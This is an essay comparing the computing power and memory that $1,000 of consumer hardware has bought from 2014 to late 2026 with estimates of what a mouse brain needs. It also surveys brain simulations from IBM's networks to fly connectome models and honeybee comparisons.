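Much of this disagreement comes from different ways of rating similar hardware. In September 2014 Nvidia launched the GeForce GTX 980, a high-end graphics card for games, at $549. It had 4 gigabytes of memory and 2,048 arithmetic units, each able to do two FLOPs per clock cycle, and ran at 1.126 billion cycles per second:

2,048 × 2 × 1.126×10^9 = 4.6×10^12 FLOP/s

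At that price, $1,000 worth of cards would do 8.4×10^12 FLOP/s, which is close to Urban's figure.

This is a peak speed, which the card reaches only if every unit has numbers to work on in every cycle. Programs usually run below it. Tianhe-2, the Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest, had a peak of 55 quadrillion FLOP/s but reached 34 quadrillion on the standard benchmark. That benchmark involves solving a huge system of equations, a task that suits such machines well. Programs that fetch data irregularly may reach only a few per cent of the peak.

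A card's speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. The GTX 980's 4.6 trillion FLOP/s is for 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal places, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) explains. With the 64-bit numbers that much scientific work needs, the card was 32 times slower, at 1.4×10^11 FLOP/s, less than half of Grace's figure for $1,000. Synapses are noisy, so a program that imitates them probably doesn't need even seven decimal places, and 32-bit speed is the fairer comparison for a mouse.

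A graphics card also needs the rest of a computer to run. Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) pointed out that a chart of falling prices for brain-sized computing scaled up the price of the cheapest chips and left out power supplies, cooling and supporting circuitry. If the rest of a 2014 computer cost $450, $1,000 bought one GTX 980, with a peak speed of 4.6×10^12 FLOP/s. If programs achieved 30% of that, the useful speed was about 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s.

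Supercomputers seem to deliver much less computing per dollar because their ratings are for measured speed on 64-bit numbers and their prices include the links between thousands of processors. In the essay that ChatGPT Lab reprinted, Urban gave Tianhe-2's cost as $390 million, which works out to 8.7×10^10 operations per second for every $1,000. That is less than a hundredth of what he thought $1,000 bought in an ordinary computer.

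### Dates for the crossing

The table gives the year in which $1,000 first bought enough speed for a mouse, under three ways of pricing hardware. Kurzweil's dates come from his formula. The dates based on Grace's price and her estimate that it falls tenfold every four years are 2015 + 4 × log10(N ÷ 3.3×10^11), where N is the speed required. The peak-speed dates come from particular chips at their launch prices. A 3.06-gigahertz Pentium 4 could do 12 billion FLOP/s in 2002, a $249 GeForce 8800 GT could do 336 billion in 2007, and AMD's $549 Radeon R9 290X could do 5.6 trillion in 2013.

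| Speed a mouse needs, FLOP/s | Kurzweil's curve | Peak speed of chips alone | Grace's price and trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 (low) | 2002 | By 2002 | 2009 |
| 10^12 (middle) | 2010 | 2007 | 2017 |
| 10^13 (Kurzweil's human figure, divided by 1,000) | 2013 | 2013 | 2021 |
| 10^14 (high) | 2017 | Not by late 2026 | 2025 |
| 10^16 (detailed copy) | 2023 | Not by late 2026 | 2033 |

The crossing came in about 2014 if matching a mouse brain takes 10^13 FLOP/s and hardware is judged by peak speed. With the middle estimate, it could have come anywhere between 2007 and 2017, so 2014 is a reasonable guess but no better than other years in that range. With the high estimate, it came much later, if it has come at all. The date depends more on the brain estimate than on the hardware price. Going from the low to the high estimate moves Grace's date by 16 years, while switching from peak speed to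 Grace's price moves the date for the middle estimate by ten.

In an article about Neurogrid, a Stanford University circuit board for simulating neurons, ZME Science reported that a personal computer of the time simulated a mouse's cortex about 9,000 times more slowly than the real cortex works. This suggests that a detailed copy was still far away. The figure is surprisingly close to the 10,000-fold slowdown expected from a computer doing 10^12 FLOP/s on a job that needs 10^16.

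### Memory

The 2014 claim looks much weaker for memory. At one byte per synapse, storing a mouse brain's synapses takes 70 to 700 gigabytes. A GTX 980 had 4 gigabytes of memory, so this would have required 18 to 175 cards, costing roughly $10,000 to $96,000.

One byte per synapse may also be too little, because it stores the strength of the connection but not which neuron the connection leads to. Identifying one neuron among 70 million takes 27 bits, or more than three bytes, so a program that stored irregular wiring in full would need over four times as much memory. Regular wiring would take less, because a program could calculate many of the connections instead of storing them.

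Cheaper kinds of memory were slower. The GTX 980 could read its own memory at 224 gigabytes per second, compared with about 25 for the main memory of an ordinary 2014 computer and about half a gigabyte per second for a solid-state drive. A drive big enough for 200 gigabytes of synapse data was affordable, but reading it all once would have taken nearly seven minutes.

Even with unlimited memory, the GTX 980's arithmetic units would have been idle most of the time for lack of data. The card could do 4.6 trillion FLOP/s but fetch only 224 billion bytes per second, so it had to do about 20 FLOPs per byte to stay busy. A simple model uses one byte and one FLOP per synapse, which would limit the card to 2.2×10^11 FLOP/s, or 5% of its peak. At that speed, it could go through 2×10^11 synapses about once a second, but a mouse has to react within a fraction of a second.

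Other programs avoid this problem by reusing what they fetch. An image-recognition network applies the same few parameters across a whole picture, and a company running a language model can use each parameter for many customers' requests at once. A computer running a single mouse brain has only one animal's experience to process. It could reuse each synapse it fetched for twenty mice with identical brains, but once the mice started learning, their synapses would differ and the computer would have to fetch each mouse's separately.

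A program can instead fetch only the synapses that a spike has just reached, which means far fewer fetches but from scattered places. The benchmark that measures how fast a computer follows links in a network, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), tests this kind of access. In AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS*, a graphics card from Nvidia's Kepler generation, which preceded the GTX 980's, scores about 10^9 TEPS while doing about 10^12 FLOP/s. The estimates for a mouse were 1.3×10^10 to 4.5×10^11 TEPS, so the card was between 13 and 450 times too slow. The true shortfall may be smaller, because a program can store side by side the thousands of synapses that one neuron makes and read them in one go.

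These calculations assume that the computer stores a number for every synapse, which a program that only has to behave like a mouse may not need to do. But the memory comparison suggests that a $1,000 computer in 2014 could not have held anything like the contents of a mouse's brain.

### Slower progress than the forecasts

In November 2025, when graphics cards were unusually cheap, an RTX 5080 with 16 gigabytes of memory cost $990, according to PC Gamer's *The latest graphics cards are all increasing in price* (2026). Its peak speed at 32 bits is 56 trillion FLOP/s, so the speed that $1,000 bought in consumer hardware had risen less than sevenfold in eleven years. Urban had expected a thousandfold rise by 2025, and Grace's trend implied a rise of about 300-fold over ten years. The card's peak speed is about 1/180 of Kurzweil's 10^16 for a human.

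Counting only 32-bit speed understates the performance of newer cards, which have extra circuits for the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on. With 16-bit numbers, these circuits do two to four times as many operations as the card's ordinary units do at 32 bits. But a comparison can exaggerate progress if it uses smaller number formats for newer cards. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises Huang's law, a popular rule, for mixing formats from 16 bits down to 4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement.

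Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, avoids the problem by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. On this measure, AI chip performance per dollar grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought 1.4×10^12 bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 and multiplying by 1,000 gives 8.8×10^13 16-bit operations per second for $1,000, close to the high estimate for a mouse.

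Epoch AI's data cover data-centre chips, and nobody can buy $1,000 worth of one. Nvidia's H100, for example, cost about $26,000 in 2025, and the prices leave out the server that the chip sits in. The trend therefore describes what a large laboratory gets for its money better than what a hobbyist gets. Performance per dollar also grew unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

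### The memory shortage of 2026

Consumer computing became more expensive during 2026. AI companies were buying so much memory that too little was left for other products, and prices rose most for graphics cards with a lot of it. Nvidia sells two almost identical versions of the RTX 5060 Ti, one with 8 gigabytes of memory and one with 16, so the difference in price is roughly what a buyer pays for the extra memory. PCGamesN's *Nvidia RTX 50 graphics cards see drastic rises above retail price* (2026) reported that between June and August the 8-gigabyte version rose from $470 to $530 and the 16-gigabyte version from $570 to $805. The extra 8 gigabytes therefore cost $100 in June and $275 in August.

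Prices kept rising in the autumn. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, found a 35% increase over three months. By October the RTX 5080 cost $2,200 in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026), and the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 cost $9,400. TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026) reported that the RTX 5090 had fallen to $6,500 by late November.

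The fastest current Nvidia card that $1,000 bought by then was the RTX 5070, with 12 gigabytes of memory. The lowest price in Tom's Hardware's *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday* (2026) was $839.99. The card peaks at 31 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, little more than half the speed of the card that $1,000 bought a year earlier, and it has less memory. Inflation accounts for only some of this. A thousand 2014 dollars are worth about $1,400 now, enough for the RTX 5070 Ti in Tom's Hardware's *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti* (2026). That card peaks at 44 trillion FLOP/s, which is still slower than the card that $990 bought in 2025.

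The figure is lower still if the $1,000 has to buy a whole computer. GamesRadar+'s *The best Black Friday deal on an RTX 5070 Ti rig* (2026) gave $2,800 as a low price for a computer containing that $1,199 card. If the card makes up the same share of the price of a $1,000 computer, it can cost about $430. An RTX 5050, which sold for around that price in the autumn, has 8 gigabytes of memory and a peak of 13 trillion FLOP/s, only about three times the speed of the GTX 980.

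### Which mouse estimates $1,000 now exceeds

The table compares the 2014 and late-2026 cards with what a mouse might need. The reading speed for the mouse assumes a program that reads 2×10^11 one-byte synapses ten times a second.

| | GTX 980 (2014) | RTX 5070 (late 2026) | Mouse brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $549 | $840 | |
| Peak speed at 32 bits, FLOP/s | 4.6×10^12 | 3.1×10^13 | 10^10 to 10^14 |
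| Memory, gigabytes | 4 | 12 | 70 to 700 |
| Memory reading speed, gigabytes per second | 224 | 672 | 2,000 |

The RTX 5070's peak is above Moravec's figures for a mouse. It is about 40 times Carlsmith's best guess, 30 times the middle estimate and three times the 10^13 FLOP/s derived from Kurzweil. It is below the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 7×10^13, and far below what a detailed copy of a mouse brain would need. A complete $1,000 computer with an RTX 5050 reaches about 4×10^12 FLOP/s if programs achieve 30% of its peak, which is still above the middle estimate but no longer above 10^13.

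$1,000 of computing hardware still falls short of a mouse brain on memory. Per dollar, the RTX 5070 has about four times the arithmetic speed of the GTX 980, but only twice the memory and twice the reading speed. It has to do 46 FLOPs for each byte it reads to reach its full speed, compared with 20 for the older card. On a simple synapse model that does one FLOP per byte, it would run at about 7×10^11 FLOP/s, slightly below the middle estimate for a mouse brain. Storing 2×10^11 synapses at one byte each takes thirteen 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti cards, which cost about $5,200 in November 2025 and $10,500 in August 2026.

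How much memory a mouse-level program needs depends on whether it must store a number for every synapse. Small programs have been more capable than their size might suggest, and Epoch AI reports that models running on consumer hardware match the performance of leading AI models within a year. If small programs can also do what a mouse does, cheap computers have been fast enough for about a decade and may have had enough memory too. But if a mouse's abilities depend on most of its synapses, a $1,000 computer still has much too little memory.

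## Computer simulations of mouse-sized brains

A $1,000 computer may lack the memory for a mouse brain's synapses, but supercomputers have had enough since 2007, when IBM researchers ran networks as large as a rodent's brain. Other groups have since run networks more than a thousand times larger than a mouse's brain. None of these simulations has behaved like a mouse. The simulations that best predict an animal's behavior are of the fruit fly. Its brain has only about 140,000 neurons, but researchers have mapped its wiring.

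### IBM's rodent-sized networks

Modha (2007), in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations*, reported simulating a network of 8 million neurons, his figure for half of a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Each neuron had 6,300 synapses, for a total of 50 billion. The network filled the one terabyte of memory in a supercomputer with 4,096 processors, and simulating one second of its activity took ten seconds. The neurons were simple threshold units, and their synapses could learn by growing stronger or weaker depending on the timing of the spikes on either side. But a program had made up the pattern of connections.

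By November the group had a network of 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses running on 32,768 processors with 8 terabytes of memory. Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, called it a rat-scale model of the cortex. The network was also about the size of an entire mouse brain. The machine's peak speed was 92 trillion FLOP/s, near the top of the plausible range for a mouse brain. When neurons fired once a second on average, the simulation ran nine times slower than real time. The neurons were connected at random.

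The network produced spikes. *Mouse cortex simulated on supercomputer* (KurzweilAI, 2007) reports that in smaller versions, groups of neurons formed spontaneously and fired in or out of step, as they do in real brains. The researchers also found that activity died out, settled down or grew into an avalanche, depending on how strong they let the synapses become. The network had no eyes, whiskers or muscles, so it could not have behaved like a rodent even with perfect wiring. Modha answered "No" to the question of whether it was a rat brain, and added that "it most certainly does not sniff cheese yet". He wanted a tool fast enough for exploring how the cortex might compute.

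### The cat-scale dispute

In 2009 the IBM group simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. The simulation used 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory (Ananthanarayanan 2009). Its local wiring now followed statistics from the visual cortex of cats. It ran about 640 times more slowly than real time at a firing rate of one spike per neuron per second.

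The work won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing, but Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, angrily called the claim a hoax. Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) reported his scientific objection. IBM had used "point neurons", which have no branches and no ion channels, the pores that carry a neuron's electrical currents, and he reckoned that this left out 99.999% of the brain. Modha had not claimed to have built a cat's brain, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reported that he kept correcting journalists who wrote "cat brain" instead of "cat-scale".

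Markram was right that the simulation was nothing like a cat, but missing detail inside the neurons was probably not the main reason. His own project, Blue Brain, included that detail. In a 2009 lecture, he promised to simulate a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. By 2024, Blue Brain had a model of part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million branching neurons of 60 types and 14.2 billion synapses. The researchers had no map of that tissue to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the program placed artificially grown neurons in a virtual volume, connected them wherever their branches came close, and then deleted connections until the density matched measurements. When the researchers simulated a touch on a whisker, the model's activity resembled recordings from real animals on a scale of milliseconds. But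 like IBM's networks, the model had no muscles to control and no task to perform.

IBM went on to build neuromorphic chips, whose circuits work like networks of spiking neurons and store data next to where they process it. Its TrueNorth chip has a million neurons with 256 synapses each and runs in real time on less than a tenth of a watt. In August 2015 IBM showed an array of 48 TrueNorth chips and compared its 48 million neurons to a small rodent's brain. The comparison was generous, because the array had only about 12 billion synapses. The array still did useful work, because its users trained networks on ordinary computers for jobs such as recognising images, then loaded the results onto the chips instead of wiring them at random.

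### A whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

The most detailed rodent simulation so far is of an entire mouse cortex. A team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The simulation models each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments. Neulite, the project behind the simulation software, describes the neurons as "perisomatic", meaning that only the part around the cell body has active ion channels and the branches conduct passively. The data on cells and wiring came from the Allen Institute's databases, which record the cortex's cell types and which regions send fibres to which, but not which individual neurons connect.

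One second of activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate, which Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire was fast for such a detailed model. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes and achieved about 7.3×10^15 FLOP/s. That is less than 2% of the machine's peak. Simulating the cortex in real time at this level of detail would take about 2.3×10^17 FLOP/s.

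Arkhipov acknowledged that the simulated synapses could not change through learning and that the model lacked neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole brain regions respond) and detailed sensory input. He said that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make the model complete or accurate.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, February 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 processors | 10 times slower than real time | Synthetic |
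| IBM, November 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | 32,768 processors | 9 times slower | Random |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 147,456 processors | 640 times slower | Statistics from cat cortex |
| TrueNorth array, 2015 | 48 million | 12 billion | 48 chips | Real time | Trained for each job |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 32 times slower | Mouse cell types and links between regions |

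Simulations of simpler neurons have reached human scale. An earlier run on Fugaku had 45 billion neurons and reproduced two rhythms of the resting brain, beta and gamma waves, according to RIKEN, which houses the machine. In September 2026 Feng and colleagues reported simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, with wiring based on brain scans. To save memory, their program recalculates connections from a fixed rule when it needs them rather than storing them all. This would not work for a brain that had learned something, because its synapses would hold information that no general rule could regenerate.

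### Activity without competence

An artificial neural network does as much arithmetic before training as after, but an image-recognition network with random parameters labels pictures no better than chance. A simulated brain with random wiring has much the same problem. Its neurons fire, and may even fire in realistic rhythms, but they aren't connected in a way that would make a mouse run when it smells a cat.

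The chance of getting a good arrangement of connections by luck is negligible. If each of IBM's 55 million neurons connects to 8,000 others, choosing the connections takes about 6 trillion yes-or-no decisions, so there are roughly 2 to the power of 6 trillion possible networks. Many of them would presumably work as well as a real brain, since no two brains are wired identically, but they are still an extremely small share of the total. Even between two roundworms of the same age, Zanichelli and colleagues report, up to half of the synaptic connections can differ.

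The synapses in IBM's simulation could learn, so in principle the network might have improved, but it had no environment to learn from and it ran slowly. An eight-week-old mouse has lived for about 4.8 million seconds. Giving the 55-million-neuron network that much experience would have occupied the supercomputer for 17 months, and the Fugaku model would need nearly five years. Testing a single learning rule that failed would use up the whole allocation of computer time. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) similarly criticizes large spiking models as poorly suited to repeated runs with different settings, even when a computer can handle them.

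Moravec thought progress came from many people trying things that mostly fail, and nobody has been able to try thousands of mouse-sized networks in simulated bodies. This is the best argument that a lack of computing power is still part of the problem. More power would allow more attempts, although researchers would still have to decide what to try.

A much smaller model suggests that a simulation's design matters a great deal. Anand Pathak and colleagues at Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook University built circuits of a few neurons each, joined them into larger regions and added the effects of neuromodulators. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* reports that the model learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories as well as laboratory animals did, with almost the same erratic progress, and without any training on the animals' data. The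 model did only this kind of task, and people had carefully designed its circuits, but IBM's far larger networks never learned anything that an animal learns.

### A worm with a known wiring diagram

If wiring is what these networks lack, the roundworm *C. elegans* should be easy to simulate, because its wiring is known and it has only 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, in 1986 after about 15 years of work. They found roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles. An ordinary computer can easily run a network of that size.

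Yet OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began simulating the animal in 2011, has reproduced only basic crawling. Its worm does not track smells, seek a comfortable temperature or learn from experience, as a real worm does. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back.

A newer model called BAAIWorm closes that loop. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, which swims in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Its builders had to go beyond the connectome, adjusting the properties of the synapses until the network's activity matched recordings from living worms. This is progress, but the model covers less than half of the worm's neurons and only one behaviour.

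The connectome is not enough partly because signals in the worm do not always follow it. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons with light and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Most of the worm's neurons also send graded signals instead of spikes, which makes their responses to a given input harder to predict.

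Training a network directly on recordings avoids the need to understand these mechanisms, but takes a lot of data. Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from the rate at which more data reduced the error, that predicting two minutes ahead would need recordings from about 8,400 worms. Computing power has not been the obstacle to simulating this animal for decades.

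### Flies

In 2009 IEEE Spectrum observed that nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. Fifteen years later Philip Shiu and colleagues came close. They used FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fly's brain, to build a network of about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. The neurons were point neurons, much like the ones Markram had objected to. Each synapse excited or inhibited the next cell according to the chemical it was predicted to release, and the strength of a connection depended on how many synapses it contained.

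Shiu and colleagues had only one number left to set, the effect of a single synapse. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron that extends the proboscis (feeding tube) fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which other neurons would respond to tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and what effect silencing or activating particular cells would have. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions.

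That is an impressive result for such a simple model, and it is hard to reconcile with Markram's view that point neurons leave out nearly everything important. IBM had similar neurons and far more of them, but Shiu and colleagues had the right wiring. Their model still fell far short of a fly. It had no body, its neurons were silent until stimulated, and its predictions concerned the feeding and grooming circuits, which are among the best understood in the brain.

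Janne Lappalainen and colleagues tested the importance of wiring in another way, by building a model of about 45,000 neurons from the fly's visual system. They fixed the connections according to anatomical data and trained the remaining properties only to detect movement in film clips. After training, the model's neurons responded selectively in the ways biologists had measured in real ones, for example to movement in a particular direction. When the researchers changed the connections or swapped excitation and inhibition, the responses mostly stopped matching those of real neurons.

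Research since then has added bodies and learning. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) connects a map of the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, to a simulated body. The model keeps Shiu's settings and produces behaviour without training. The paper also shows how much a model depends on the quality of its map. In this map, the cells the fly uses to remember smells have about 37 outgoing connections each, compared with about 200 in an earlier map. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead uses the connectome as the architecture of a controller that moves a simulated body.

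*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) adds odour learning to a model of the fly brain. The connectome does not specify how synapses change, so the author had to supply this. The model also needed a correction to 44 neurons that excite their neighbours partly through electrical junctions, which the connectome leaves out. The model fully reproduced eight of 13 benchmark results from Shiu's work, partly reproduced three, and failed to reproduce two.

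Simulating a fly's nervous system doesn't take much hardware. Engineers have run fly connectomes on Intel's neuromorphic Loihi 2 chips, and *FPGAFly* (2026) fits 166,700 neurons, about the number in a fly's entire central nervous system, on a single chip. A mouse has more than 400 times as many neurons, and nobody has a complete map of their connections.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in this way is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS project, a consortium that began in 2016, published the map in 2025. The researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse while it watched videos, over 14 sessions of 80 minutes. They then sliced the same tissue, imaged it with electron microscopes and used AI to trace the cells. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons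 and 523 million synapses. If the whole brain were equally dense, it would have about 2.3×10^11 synapses, close to the middle estimate for a mouse.

The map is still partly a draft. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 axons, the long output fibres, or about one for every 70 neurons. The uncorrected parts are unreliable as a circuit diagram because a tracing error can attach a fibre to the wrong cell. The volume also cuts off fibres from elsewhere, including those that bring signals from the eyes, so nobody could expect the mapped tissue to see by itself.

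Eric Wang and colleagues took a different approach to the same part of the brain, training an artificial network on about 900 minutes of recordings to predict how 67,000 neurons respond to videos. One part of the network calculates what falls on the mouse's retina from the video and the position of its pupil. A second tracks the animal's behaviour, including its running speed. A shared core combines this information over time, and a final part converts the core's output into a prediction for each neuron. The researchers trained the core on eight mice, then froze it and fitted only the other parts to each new mouse. This method predicted activity more accurately than training a separate network for each mouse.

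They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, adjusted for the slight differences in how real neurons respond each time the mouse sees the same video. The network also made good predictions for videos that were not in its training data, and its artificial neurons responded most strongly to the same edge angles and image positions as the real neurons they modeled. It is a good model of what the visual cortex does while a mouse watches a screen, but it does not choose actions in response to the video, and its internal connections do not match the mouse's. It was also trained on calcium signals, which miss some spikes.

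Such a network would count as mouse-level AI if it predicted everything a mouse would do next, even though it is not an emulation. But nobody has recorded anything close to all the activity and behaviour it would have to learn from.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Even a perfect connectome of a mouse would be a picture of one dead brain at one moment. Several things that affect behaviour do not appear in it, or appear only indirectly:

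- How strongly each synapse acts. Microscope images show its position and size, but reveal little about the receptor molecules that determine its effect.
- How each neuron responds to its inputs, which depends on the ion channels in its membrane.
- Electrical junctions between neurons, which mapping projects often miss.
- Chemical signals that spread beyond synapses. Researchers have identified 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical signalling molecules, and have sensors for only a few.
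- The rules by which experience changes synapses.
- The body and its surroundings. Hormones, muscles and whiskers shape what the brain does from moment to moment.

Modellers can fill some of these gaps by adjusting unknown values until the model's activity matches recordings. But many different combinations of values produce similar activity, so a good match does not prove that the model will behave correctly in a new situation.

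The fly results suggest that rough guesses are sometimes enough, since Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and still predicted a good deal. But reflexes such as feeding may be an easy case because they run through short, stable pathways. A mouse finding its way around an unfamiliar barn relies on synapses that changed a few minutes earlier.

Zanichelli and colleagues judge that mammal simulations are still at the proof-of-concept stage. They scored existing models of all species on ten aspects of realism, and none did well on all ten. They consider a shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. No foreseeable technology can record all of a mouse's neurons at once, because light scatters in deep tissue, so researchers will have to infer how most of the brain works from its structure. They recommend learning to do that in worms, fish and flies first. They also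 estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress may be slow partly because the field is so small.

Mapping a mouse brain is becoming cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that it would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and $100 million, because researchers can swell the tissue to make its details visible under light microscopes, tell neurons apart with coloured labels, and check the tracing with AI. If that is right, somebody could have a mouse connectome in the early 2030s.

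### Allen and Kurzweil on where the software comes from

The usefulness of such a map was already disputed in 2011. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder whose institute later supplied the data for the Fugaku model, wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that faster computers only run existing software faster, so better hardware alone would not produce the software for human-level intelligence. People could create that software by working out how brains think and writing programs on the same principles, by copying a brain in detail, or by building intelligence from scratch.

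Allen and Greaves expected each route to be slow. Each discovery about the brain reveals more that needs explaining, which slows progress in understanding it, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They thought copying a brain would also require understanding it, because a copyist has to know what the parts do. For example, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. They expected building AI from scratch to be slow because the AI programs of the time were brittle and failed outside the narrow tasks they were designed for.

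Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, arguing that a brain cannot contain more inborn design than the genome that builds it. He estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concerns the brain. This is less than many software products, so he concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from repeating a modest number of patterns. Google's co-founder Larry Page had made a similar argument in February 2007. Modha reported at the time that Page had reasoned from the size of human DNA that the brain's algorithms were "probably not that complicated".

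The fly simulations partly support Kurzweil's view. Lappalainen and colleagues modeled a large part of the fly's visual system as 721 copies of the same column of cells, and they set most properties by cell type instead of neuron by neuron. Shiu's results also count against the strongest version of Allen's view, since a wiring map and one adjustable number were enough to predict how many neurons would respond, without first explaining what each neuron was for. Shiu and colleagues did need some prior knowledge, because they chose that number using a feeding circuit that biologists had studied for years.

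The worm fits Allen's view better. Its genome is small, its wiring has been published and its behaviour is simple, yet after forty years of study nobody has written a program that does everything it does. The size of a genome limits how long the brain's inborn design can be, but even a short program can be very hard to find. Animals also have to learn after their genomes have built them. Kurzweil accepted that experience adds a lot of information, but answered that AI systems can learn too.

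Allen has so far been right about copying mammal brains. Building AI without copying a brain has gone better than he expected, and has already reproduced parts of a fly's behaviour. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to control a physically realistic simulated fly body, using trial and error and imitation of recorded flies. The network learned to walk, fly, turn sharply and steer through winding trenches without using any of the fly's wiring.

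## Experiments that give animals and machines the same task

Vaxenburg's network moved a simulated fly's body well, but nobody compared its performance with a real fly's. Such a comparison requires a task that both the program and the animal can attempt, and researchers have found such tasks for bees, mice and rats. On several of them, programs using far less computing power than the animal's brain have matched or beaten the animal's score. The programs usually needed much more practice than the animals, and most could do nothing else.

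### Honeybees and unfamiliar pictures

Honeybees can learn to recognise what kind of picture they are seeing, even when the picture is new to them. In 2004 Shaowu Zhang and colleagues trained bees to fly through a maze with three chambers. Each bee saw a sample picture near the entrance, then chose among four pictures further in, and found sugar water at the one that matched. After three days and about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then replaced the matching picture with a different one of the same kind as the sample, for example another star-shaped flower. The bees still scored about 60%, although nobody had trained them to sort pictures into kinds.

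In December 2020 an intern at Open Philanthropy, which had published Carlsmith's review, compared the bees with an image-recognition network built by Lee and colleagues in 2019. The network saw one example of each of five kinds of object and then sorted new pictures into those kinds with 72.8% accuracy. The bees would probably have scored about 55% if they had chosen among five pictures instead of four. They also saw less detail, because at their distance the pictures looked about 20 pixels wide, compared with 32 for the network.

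The intern estimated the network's compute from a similar, larger one that uses about 5×10^8 FLOP for each picture. Lee's network had fewer layers and took smaller pictures, so it needed only about 2×10^7. The estimate for the bee counts signals at synapses, as Carlsmith did for people. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Assuming 0.3 spikes per second, 10 FLOP per spike at each synapse, and 10,000 FLOP/s for each neuron to compute whether it fires, a bee's brain does:

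10^9 × 0.3 × 10 + 10^6 × 10^4 = 1.3×10^10 FLOP/s

About a third of a bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which handle learning and much of vision, so the bee could use about 4×10^9 FLOP/s for the task. If it takes five seconds to choose, it uses 2×10^10 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the network.

The five-second figure is a guess, and the other numbers are not much more reliable. With Carlsmith's lowest and highest values for spikes and neurons, the bee uses between about 15 and 90,000 times as much compute as the network. This estimate covers only running the network. Training it took far more compute, and so, in a sense, did the bee's evolution.

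The bees were much more sample-efficient, meaning that they needed less experience to master the task. Lee and colleagues had trained their network on tens of thousands of labelled pictures, arranged as practice for this kind of test. The bees needed only about 80 visits and a handful of pictures, although they already had experience of flying and looking at flowers.

The main objection to the comparison is that a bee's brain does much more than classify pictures. The same neurons help the bee judge distances, notice movement and land, so a network built for one job ought to be more efficient. One critic guessed that allowing for this would reduce the factor of 1,000 to about 20.

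The same objection applies to estimates of a whole brain's processing from image recognition. Moravec made one in the 1970s by multiplying the million fibres of the human optic nerve by ten images a second and by a thousand successive layers of simple operations. This gave 10^10 operations per second for human vision. Carlsmith's later estimate depends heavily on what share of the visual cortex classifies pictures. He considered shares from 0.3% to 10%, a range that alone changes the result by a factor of about 30.

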